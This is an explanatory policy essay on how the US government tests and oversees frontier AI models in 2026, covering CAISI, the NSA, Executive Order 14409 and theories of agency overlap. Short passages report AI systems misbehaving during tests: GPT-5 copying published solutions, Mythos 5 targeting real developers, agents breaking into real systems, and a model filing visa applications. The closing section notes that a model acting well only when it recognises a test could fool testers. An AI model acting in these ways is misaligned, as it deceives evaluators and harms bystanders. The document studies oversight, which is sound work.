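# Where government expertise for overseeing frontier AI should sit

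## What does overseeing frontier AI require of a government?

To oversee frontier AI, a government must find out what the most capable AI models can do and act on what it finds. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the set changes every few months. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download and run it. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's model-testing centre, judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December. On narrow hacking tasks, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put GLM-5.2 level with an American model from February. Anyone could therefore download abilities that a few companies had controlled months earlier.

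Governments care about frontier AI because the same capability can be used for good or harm. A model that finds a software flaw for the software's owner can also find it for a thief. Governments also start with less expertise than the companies building these models. Government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the development of nuclear technology, so the state understood what it had made. Private companies lead in AI, and *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes technical expertise as concentrated in a handful of them. A government that wants to form its own view has to hire people who could work for those companies, and then ask the companies for access.

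### One test, from access to finding

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. A good example is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026, and the two institutes published their finding a week later.

A government first needs access to the model. When Kimi K3 was tested, Moonshot had not yet published its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and the way the company hosted it limited testers to only part of their usual set of tests. GLM-5.2 had been easier to test because CAISI could download the weights, run them on its own cloud servers, and check the set-up by reproducing scores that Z.ai had reported. Testing closed American models requires the developer's help. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions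 unavailable to the public, with some of the outer safeguards switched off, because a model that keeps refusing requests shows little about what it could do.

The testers placed Kimi K3 in "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines, and told it to attack. The full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It reached step 17 on average and completed the full attack once. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable completed the attack in six and seven out of ten attempts.

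Evaluators also have to explain those numbers in terms an official can use. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading models, but could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself once someone had directed it and given it access to the network. They also noted that the simulated network has no defenders, that a model faces no consequences for tripping an alarm, and that the designers deliberately built in a route through the network. An official who read only the score could easily assume it predicted how the model would do against a well-defended target, such as a bank.

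Much of the skill lies in knowing when not to trust a test score. NIST reported that CAISI staff, reading transcripts from an older hacking benchmark, found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had looked up a published solution online and submitted it. Tests also quickly become too easy. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. By July four closed models had finished it. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, the top score in CAISI's July report was 57%. On September 1 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported 100% for the company's new model. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from more recent flaws. Axios'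 *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index as saying that evaluations meant to last for years are "saturated in months."

The tests carry their own risks. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that during a British exercise the model targeted real software developers, one of whom rejected a malicious code change. AISI found no resulting harm. It has since searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour and is adding live monitoring.

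### Five functions

Running such tests is only the first of five functions in overseeing AI:

- Measuring: testing what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold.
- Advising: explaining to officials what a result means and what they could do about it.
- Deciding: choosing whether to act, which involves weighing a risk against money, diplomacy and everything else a government wants.
- Enforcing: making a company comply.
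- Responding to incidents: limiting the damage when a model or its user causes harm, and learning the cause.

One body need not do all five. American transport has kept some of them apart for half a century. In 1967 Congress placed the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, inside the new Department of Transportation. In 1974 it moved the board out, because the department's own rules and operations might have contributed to a crash. The board can make recommendations but cannot regulate anyone. According to NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 12,700 recommendations it has closed. That is the board's own figure and excludes open recommendations, but it suggests that a body can get its advice followed without the power to enforce it. The comparison is limited because crash investigators arrive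 after the event, with the public watching, whereas model testers often have to convince people before anything has gone wrong.

The functions were also split in the first American order against a frontier model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The Miami Herald cited a person close to the company as saying that the government had tested the model and approved its release. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or its sibling, Mythos 5. The order responded to a reported method of getting round the safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic then trained new safeguards, and CyberScoop reported, based on the company's account, that CAISI stress-tested them.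 The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30.

Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that administers export controls. When a House committee asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler answered that CAISI, another part of the department, was responsible for assessment (S&P Global, 2026). CAISI did the measurement, the department's leadership made the decision, the bureau held the legal authority, and the company made the repair. This division of work is reasonable, but outsiders could not see how the measurement had shaped the decision. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted at the time that the government had published neither the order nor the reasons for it.

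### Capacity and authority

Technical capacity is the staff, computing power, model access and secure facilities needed to evaluate frontier AI. Authority is the legal power to demand information, set rules or stop a release. A government can have plenty of one and little of the other.

Kessler's bureau has authority but relies on others for testing, whereas AISI has built some of the best public tests but lacks such authority. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that no one is required to tell Parliament or the public when a developer declines to hand over a model before release.

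Current American policy mixes the two. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, provides for a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency determines whether a model passes the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners. The framework is voluntary, and the order states that it authorises no licensing or preclearance. Kessler told the same House committee that companies that stay away now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal".

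People who disagree about how much power the state should have over AI still share an interest in where the government's expertise sits. A licensing regime with poor testers would block the wrong models. A government that prefers to leave companies alone will still receive an alarming report at some point, and without testers it trusts, it will have to guess whether the report is right.

### The American bodies

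Eight bodies come up repeatedly in the American debate. Unless another source is cited, the descriptions below draw on *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a mid-2026 guide from Horizon, which places experts in federal offices.

- CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and in 2026 took the name on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page. CAISI is the name it bore through most of the disputes over its future.
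- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the Pentagon's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, with one of the government's deepest pools of technical cyber talent. In August 2026 a top official said that it wanted access to "all" AI models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and advises the operators of critical infrastructure. It had lost about a third of its staff in the year before the guide appeared.
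- The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) is a White House office that Congress created in 2021 to coordinate cyber policy. It has a few dozen staff and reportedly led much of the drafting of the June order.
- The Office of Science and Technology Policy is the White House science office. Agencies must consult its director on the classified test.
- The Treasury has long guarded the security of banks. It was new to AI policy in 2026, yet the order made it a co-leader of the classified test and put it in charge of a clearinghouse for software flaws.
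- The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories own some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Three of them design nuclear weapons and have classified facilities.
- The Director of National Intelligence leads the work of tracking foreign AI. In October 2026 the director, Jay Clayton, also took over the White House's AI portfolio, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*.

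These bodies already share some of the work. CAISI leads a taskforce on testing for national-security risks. By May 2026 it drew on more than ten agencies, according to NIST's page *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. An open dispute emerged that year over which of these bodies should lead.

### Six tests of a competent arrangement

One broad checklist for AI governance, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), proposes six dimensions of readiness, from institutions to international coordination. Deciding where expertise should sit calls for narrower questions that could be answered from staffing records, dates and published findings.

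1. Skilled staff. Can the people in the job build a test, run it and catch a false result, and do they stay? Numbers of hires and departures bear on this, as does the time a body takes to replace a worn-out test. A line in an order assigning it the task does not.

2. Access to models. Do testers get the model early enough, and in a form that shows its limits? The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary framework leaves gaps if major developers stay out, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

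3. Freedom from conflicting goals. Does the body have another job that an unwelcome finding would damage? CAISI must test for danger and also help secure American dominance of international standards. Its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 found Chinese models trailing American ones, which is no evidence of what it would publish about a dangerous American model. The NSA has a different difficulty. Mingyan Liu objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that its director both sets the standard for a covered model and rules on who meets it, so nobody outside is placed to catch a mistake.

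4. Influence on decisions. Did the finding reach the person deciding before the decision, and did it make a difference? Dates and testimony can settle the first half. The second is harder, and the Fable 5 case shows how little an outsider may have to go on.

5. Secrets and public information. Can the body handle classified material and still tell the public enough? CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, and it publishes methods and scores. The White House finished its framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had still not released it on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

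6. Durability. Would the arrangement survive a new president or a new secretary? President Biden's main AI order, of October 2023, lasted until January 20, 2025, when Trump rescinded it on the first day of the new term. The June 2026 order could go the same way, and it relies on existing funds. A statute, a separate budget line and staff who remain after a handover are better signs.

No arrangement is likely to meet all six requirements well. An agency that does classified work can test for things a civilian office isn't allowed to discuss, but it will publish less. Distance from the White House protects testers from pressure, but it may mean that nobody there reads their reports.

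## Who tests frontier models in the United States, and why is it disputed?

CAISI does most of the US government's publicly known testing of frontier models, and the NSA is in charge of a classified test. Neither has the power to stop a release. During 2026 a shifting group of White House and cabinet officials held that power in practice, and they disagreed about who should do the testing and whether the government should have a settled role in it.

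The appointments, orders and resignations in this dispute are on the record. Most accounts of the motives behind them come from what unnamed officials told the press, and some of those officials worked for the competing offices, so these accounts deserve more caution.

### From safety institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). The institute could not compel companies to do anything, but under agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, it received their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not make the testing transparent to the public and did not include other leading developers.

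In November 2024 the institute founded its interagency taskforce, called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). The institute, a civilian office, would lead, and experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, among others, would help it test for dangers that Commerce staff know less about, such as nuclear weapons. Eighteen months later the administration was arguing over whether the security agencies should lead instead, with the civilian office supporting them.

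The institute continued under a new name after the change of president. On June 3, 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations," but he kept the testing. CAISI would test for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign models and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Lutnick made it the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI.

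CAISI held that title only because one cabinet secretary had said so. Congress had not written CAISI's duties into law, so no other department had to respect them.

### Mythos brings in the other agencies

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks the same day, according to Horizon. By May the NSA was also testing Mythos, several people familiar with the matter told Defense One (2026).

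The government was also in a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk because it would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. A federal court ruled against that designation in August.

CAISI may have lost a director over this quarrel. In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, then dropped him within days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that the White House had removed Burns four days into the job, a move attributed partly to hostility towards Anthropic. In Mitchell's milder account, Burns was still going through the hiring formalities when the department chose somebody else. On the record, Commerce confirmed only that it had selected Chris Fall, who had run the Energy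 Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. A department official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

At the end of April, ONCD, led by National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, began its own talks with the big AI companies. A source told TechCentral.ie that the office's lawyer asked industry representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements at the start of the meetings.

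CAISI, meanwhile, remained the point of contact. On May 5 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let the centre evaluate models before release. The same day, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the West Wing and the National Security Council were also negotiating with the leading companies and might reach an agreement within weeks.

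A few days later the notice disappeared from NIST's website, though its text survives in the agency's emailed bulletin. In August, Hadas Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’* for CNN cited anonymous sources who said the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with a planned executive order. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reported that CAISI staff were told to take the page down but not why. Both accounts could be true. The deletion did not itself cancel any agreement, and two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer in July that its testing had continued.

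### The plan for a centre among the spies

ONCD proposed that the main tests be done instead at a large AI evaluation centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates America's spy agencies. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, the original Washington Post report by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, described an administration "sharply split" over a larger role for intelligence agencies. It relied on two people who spoke anonymously because the proposal was not public.

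Commerce officials argued that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if intelligence agencies ran the tests. They added that other countries would see safety testing as a weapon, according to The Next Web. A commentator in Lawfare wrote that ONCD's proposal made "a lot of sense", given what the intelligence agencies know about hacking, but noted that CAISI had a head start. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told Defense One that Commerce should have a role too.

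Neither office published its case, so these arguments are second-hand. They also leave out much of the conflict. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, Politico, 2026) describes what people involved called a "knife fight". Within the camp that wanted more oversight, Bessent complained that Cairncross was moving too slowly. Another camp, made up of pro-industry aides, wanted less oversight from anybody.

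### The order that Trump cancelled

The White House planned to settle the matter with an executive order on May 21, and invited the heads of the leading AI companies to watch President Trump sign it. It canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying in. Trump publicly said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and feared it would get in the way of America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026).

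The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that David Sacks, who had recently left the post of White House AI czar, reportedly telephoned Trump that morning without telling other officials. Sacks reportedly passed on a worry from parts of the industry that a voluntary review would in practice become a licensing requirement. An unnamed official said the call "derailed" the order.

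Accounts of the draft agree on the broad outline. Wendler, Nickel and colleagues (2026) reported in Politico's *Trump’s big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*, citing five sources, that the plan would have national security and civilian agencies share the reviews. The Daily Signal's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (2026) expected ONCD to write the framework. Companies could volunteer a model for review up to 90 days before release.

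Reports of the draft order differ on what CAISI would have received. The Next Web, citing a text Axios had obtained, reported that the draft gave CAISI "a formal mandate" and created reporting requirements for companies. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who also worked from a leaked draft, mention neither. In their account, the NSA would have led the classified benchmark, and the order would have extended CAISI's existing testing agreements, mostly by adding coordination between agencies.

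The public evidence does not settle this, though it favours Frazier and Rozenshtein. The clause ruling out licensing that they quote from the draft matches word for word the one Trump signed twelve days later. The signed order contains no mandate for CAISI. Someone may have cut one in those twelve days, but reporting requirements would have been odd in a draft whose review process was voluntary.

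### What section 3 of the order provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Section 3, as published in the Federal Register, divides the work on frontier models as follows.

| Task | Who does it | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build the classified benchmark and design the voluntary framework, within 60 days | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | The National Cyber Director (on behalf of the White House chief of staff), the president's science adviser, and NIST (on behalf of the commerce secretary) |
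| Make the determination about "covered frontier models" | The director of the NSA | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the Pentagon |
| Choose the "trusted partners" that get a model early | Developers together with "the Federal Government" | No agency named |

The order does not name CAISI. It gives CAISI's parent, NIST, a consulting role in designing the test but lists no role for NIST in deciding which models are covered. This is much less than serving as the industry's primary point of contact, although the order does not withdraw that title. A developer that wants to know whether its model is covered may "engage the Federal Government", but the order does not specify which office to contact.

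The wording about the NSA is also imprecise. The agencies are to determine "the threshold" at which a model counts as covered, and "such a determination" then falls to the NSA director. Under a strict reading, the director sets the threshold. Someone must also decide whether each model meets it, and most readers assume that the director does, but the text does not state this explicitly.

The draft order set a 90-day review before a model's release. The signed order instead gives the government access for up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, which may happen well before public release. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), a blog post about White House meetings with four companies on August 3 and 4, describes the finished framework as allowing 30 days before public release. A blog is weak evidence, and the White House had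 not published the framework as of September, so outsiders could not check which version the companies had accepted.

The bar on licensing is narrow. Section 3(c) provides that "nothing in this section" authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models, but it does not stop the government from using powers it already has. Section 5 expressly preserves the legal authority of every department, so the Commerce Department kept its power over exports.

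Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA are to work with companies on protecting data centres and advanced AI, possibly through joint testing; Commerce is again not listed.

### How releases worked in practice

Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce used its export powers against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to switch both models off. It was the strongest intervention yet against an American model, even though the new framework gave Commerce only a consulting role.

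CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, according to Transformer, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do. Transformer judges that this work had little influence on the outcome. Citing Politico, it lists those who weighed in on the government's first response: Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick, the export-control chief Jeffrey Kessler and three White House aides. Fall joined the following Monday for technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

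Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) gives a similar picture. Wiles, a political strategist who had rarely dealt with AI, was receptive to Bessent's fears for the banks, while Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, the White House's economic policy office, continued Sacks's pro-industry line. Both outlets rely heavily on insiders, who tend to notice personalities more than test reports. Still, both place the dispute among the president's senior staff, and neither describes a procedure for using CAISI's results to reach a decision.

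Around the same time, Hadas Gold reported, the White House asked OpenAI to release its most advanced model, GPT-5.6, only to partners that the government had approved. The request was not based on a published order. OpenAI objected that this arrangement could not continue, and later released the model widely. Transformer describes the administration as "delaying then approving" the model.

Some people call this de facto approval, which is a fair description of June 2026. The companies could not count on releasing a model against the government's wishes, whatever section 3(c) provides. But neither episode tested the new framework, because the agencies had until August 1 to build it. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May about the government acting without a framework, quoting the former White House adviser Dean Ball, who called government access through back channels "opaque and essentially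 lawless". Sacks reportedly feared that the draft would lead to licensing by stealth, but the government's improvised method came closer to that than anything in the draft.

The administration's defenders say that AI touches many industries, so many departments should be involved, and that a fixed regime would soon be out of date. Both arguments are somewhat persuasive, but neither explains why companies were still confused in August about which kinds of model the framework covered, as people familiar with the matter told CNN.

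Open models are exempt from the process, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A senior executive briefed on the policy, who stayed anonymous for fear of angering officials, told the paper that the exemption made no sense because open models can be just as dangerous. The exemption leaves a large gap because open Chinese models are only months behind the best closed ones.

### CAISI's money, staff and silence

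CAISI is tiny for the work people want it to do. In August 2026 CNN put its staff at roughly 30 and its annual funding at under $15 million. A month earlier, Transformer had reported that the funding consisted of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology. In November an Associated Press story, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), gave a figure of $10 million a year, probably because it left out the loan. Britain's AISI has more than three times as many staff. One bill in Congress would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and write its job into law.

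It is harder to establish how many evaluations these 30 people have done, because neither NIST's May notice nor later accounts from CNN, Transformer and the Associated Press gave a total. Recent releases give some idea of the likely demand. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months, and Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI could review everything that might queue up in a 90-day window. A 30-day window would leave it less time for each model.

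AISI, the better-funded tester, appears to have found more vulnerabilities than CAISI. Transformer noted that the safety documents OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding several and CAISI with none. This evidence is suggestive at best, because companies choose what goes into those documents and CAISI may have reported findings that the companies kept private.

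CAISI also lost much of its ability to communicate publicly. Transformer reported that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Hadas Gold's sources said that after the deletion in May, the White House told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of interagency meetings. If that is accurate, it would have undercut TRAINS, a taskforce meant to bring agencies together.

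The ban on publishing cannot have been complete, because CAISI and AISI jointly published their assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in late July. The administration may still have allowed reports on foreign systems while holding back those on American ones, but no official has confirmed such a rule. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

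Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that a Commerce spokesperson confirmed on July 20 that Fall had resigned after three months, and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. A department official said that everyone had understood the appointment as interim from the start, but the department's April statement had introduced Fall as "the next Director" and had not mentioned that the role was temporary. Commerce expected to name a successor within weeks. In August Representative Ro Khanna wrote to Lutnick about the vacancy, and by November 8 CAISI still had no permanent head.

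It was losing other people too. In July Transformer counted Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, among the centre's staff. A month later CNN described him as "previously" the centre's senior technical adviser.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that AI agents had broken into real computer systems during testing. The White House's main response was a voluntary accord with AI companies, which Trump announced on September 29 when he hosted AI executives. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the accord as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories are SpaceX (which now owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, did not sign.

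Mark Zuckerberg of Meta explained the scheme in remarks reported in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Each company reviews its own risks, outside auditors and evaluators check the work, and the company's board then reviews the auditors' reports. Zuckerberg called it "a start". He described no step at which a government tester sees the findings. Trump had asked for "tremendous self-policing", and by November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the results.

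On October 4 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group answers to Trump and Wiles. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) adds the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and Sacks. Neither list includes the commerce secretary, whose department houses CAISI.

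ONCD had wanted an evaluation centre in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. In October, the director instead received the job of coordinating policy, with no public sign of a laboratory or testers.

The SI Force acted before it had a charter. According to a State Department spokesman, the task force took its first "action" because an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test (Ashley Gold, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Semafor, 2026). The task force told AI companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

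The task force adopted its charter on October 15. Ashley Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that this gave the group 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to finish its report. The report is to cover the risks and opportunities of AI and what the federal government should be responsible for. The task force also commissioned the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study the risks, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models. Sacks joined that council after leaving the White House, so he now belongs to both the task force and the council advising it.

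### Did CAISI's leaders move to the White House?

On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI six months earlier, or around April. Each account favors the speaker's own side. If the Commerce account is true, Lutnick offered to share control of CAISI weeks before the department fought to keep testing away from the intelligence agencies.

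The plan's outcome is only partly known. On November 8 the Associated Press, citing two former government officials, reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report "informally" to a White House office. This is a looser arrangement than the transfer described in October. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The report suggests that the line of command has shifted somewhat, but no public order shows who now approves CAISI's findings.

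Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or bury results to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. In June, decision-makers paid little attention to CAISI's work, and a move might help with that. But it would also bring the testers closer to the office that reportedly had them delete their own announcement.

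### The December deadlines

The accord originally set no deadlines. The SI Force and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting on December 3, and the White House then published them. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. These controls are meant, among other things, to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027.

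The commitment on boards is weaker, since each company only "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review its compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor as late as December 31 and still be on schedule.

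According to Stan's account, Clayton, Michael, Kupor, Ferguson and Kratsios represented the administration. The account mentions nobody from Commerce or CAISI. The meeting also covered recent AI discoveries in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The White House repeated "the government's assessment" that these discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, but the published remarks did not name the agency that made the assessment.

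## When does rivalry between agencies help, and when does it harm?

The dispute of 2026 left at least two American agencies, CAISI and the NSA, testing frontier models, while several other offices competed to direct the work. Such overlap is common in American government. *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip* cites a count showing that the average law gives power to almost three executive agencies. Some scholars think overlap is wasteful, while others think it protects against one agency's mistakes. In AI testing, its value depends mostly on whether two testers would make different mistakes and on what officials do when the testers disagree.

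### Why agencies defend some tasks and refuse others

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that the people who run agencies care more about autonomy, meaning the freedom to do their job without interference from rivals or outsiders, than about growth. He thought economists were mostly wrong in their frequent assumption that agencies want to grow. The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012) summarises the three groups of agency staff Wilson described: operators do the front-line work, managers absorb political shocks, and executives guard the agency's turf.

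Agency executives defend their control over a clear task partly because they control little else. They cannot keep a surplus, cannot freely move money and staff to where these would do the most good, and must pursue goals that somebody else chose, according to Wikisum's *Wilson*, a graduate student's notes on Wilson's book.

The same motive leads agencies to turn work down. In Wilson's account, J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement for years because he thought the work might corrupt its agents. A new task can also blur an agency's mission and give it new ways to fail in public.

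An agency that asks to test AI models may therefore be trying to keep a rival out, so its eagerness is weak evidence that it would do the job well. The NSA's wish for access to "all" models fits Wilson's theory, but it fits equally well with a sincere belief that the NSA would find dangers other agencies miss, and an outsider can't easily tell which explanation is right. Wilson's account also suggests that if an agency's main business lies elsewhere, its leaders may accept responsibility for the testing and then neglect it.

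### Agencies as political bargains

The political scientist Terry Moe wrote in 1989 that American public bureaucracy "is not designed to be effective" (quoted in Wikisum's *Moe*). He argued that the groups that win a fight over a new agency want it to work but also expect to lose power one day, so they bind it with rules that their opponents will find hard to undo. The losers usually have enough votes to demand a concession, and they ask for features that will slow the agency down.

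Workplace safety is one of Moe's cases. One federal body writes and enforces the standards, and a separate commission hears employers' appeals. Moe traced the split to bargaining between unions and business. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) treats the same split as good design, because the people who write the rules don't also judge the cases. Both accounts could be right, since a bargain sometimes produces a sensible structure.

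Amy Zegart's *Flawed by Design* (1999) argued that interest groups focus less on national security agencies than on other agencies, and Congress has less to gain from them, so presidents and existing agencies do more of the designing. When the government created the CIA in 1947, the military departments already had their own intelligence services and worked to keep the CIA weak. Howell and Lewis (2002) similarly argue that presidents have a great deal of say over an agency's design before they appoint anyone to it or propose its budget.

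CAISI's history looks more like Zegart's account than Moe's: presidents and their departments did the designing, and Congress hardly took part.

When Congress does take part, it may be able to pass a law only by giving agencies overlapping authority. Freeman and Rossi explain this with a simple model in which the House, the Senate and the president are setting standards for car emissions. Each prefers a different balance between a cleaner environment and protection for established car makers. Two agencies already exist, one more concerned with the environment and the other with the industry. Either agency, acting alone, would choose a policy that at least one of the three lawmakers likes less than having no new law. If the agencies share the job, they have to compromise, probably on a policy that all three lawmakers prefer to no law. The lawmakers therefore give the job to both agencies.

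This explains why politicians agree to overlap, but it doesn't show that the shared programme will work. Freeman and Rossi acknowledge that nothing guarantees the agencies will reach the outcome the lawmakers hoped for. They also think a lot of overlap is accidental. In 2007, for example, the Supreme Court read an old clean-air law as covering greenhouse gases. That gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power over greenhouse gas emissions from cars, whose fuel economy another agency already regulated.

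### What a second tester adds

Martin Landau made the classic case for overlap in a 1969 essay. It opens with an airliner that landed safely despite a damaged rudder because the pilot compensated with other parts of the aircraft. Landau argued that government needs spare parts too. In a passage reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he wrote that if an organisation had only the "absolutely minimal number of parts," then "error could not be detected."

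His argument depends heavily on the assumption that the parts fail independently. As an invented example, suppose that a tester misses a dangerous capability 20% of the time. If a second tester is equally good and its errors are unrelated to the first's, both will miss the capability only 4% of the time (20% of 20%).

Now suppose that the errors have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means the testers always fail together. The chance that both miss is then 0.2 × 0.2 plus 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 12%. The second tester still helps, but only half as much as it would if the errors were unrelated.

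Testers of AI models can fail together in many ways. They may rely on the same public benchmarks or face the same limits on access, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test could fool both institutes.

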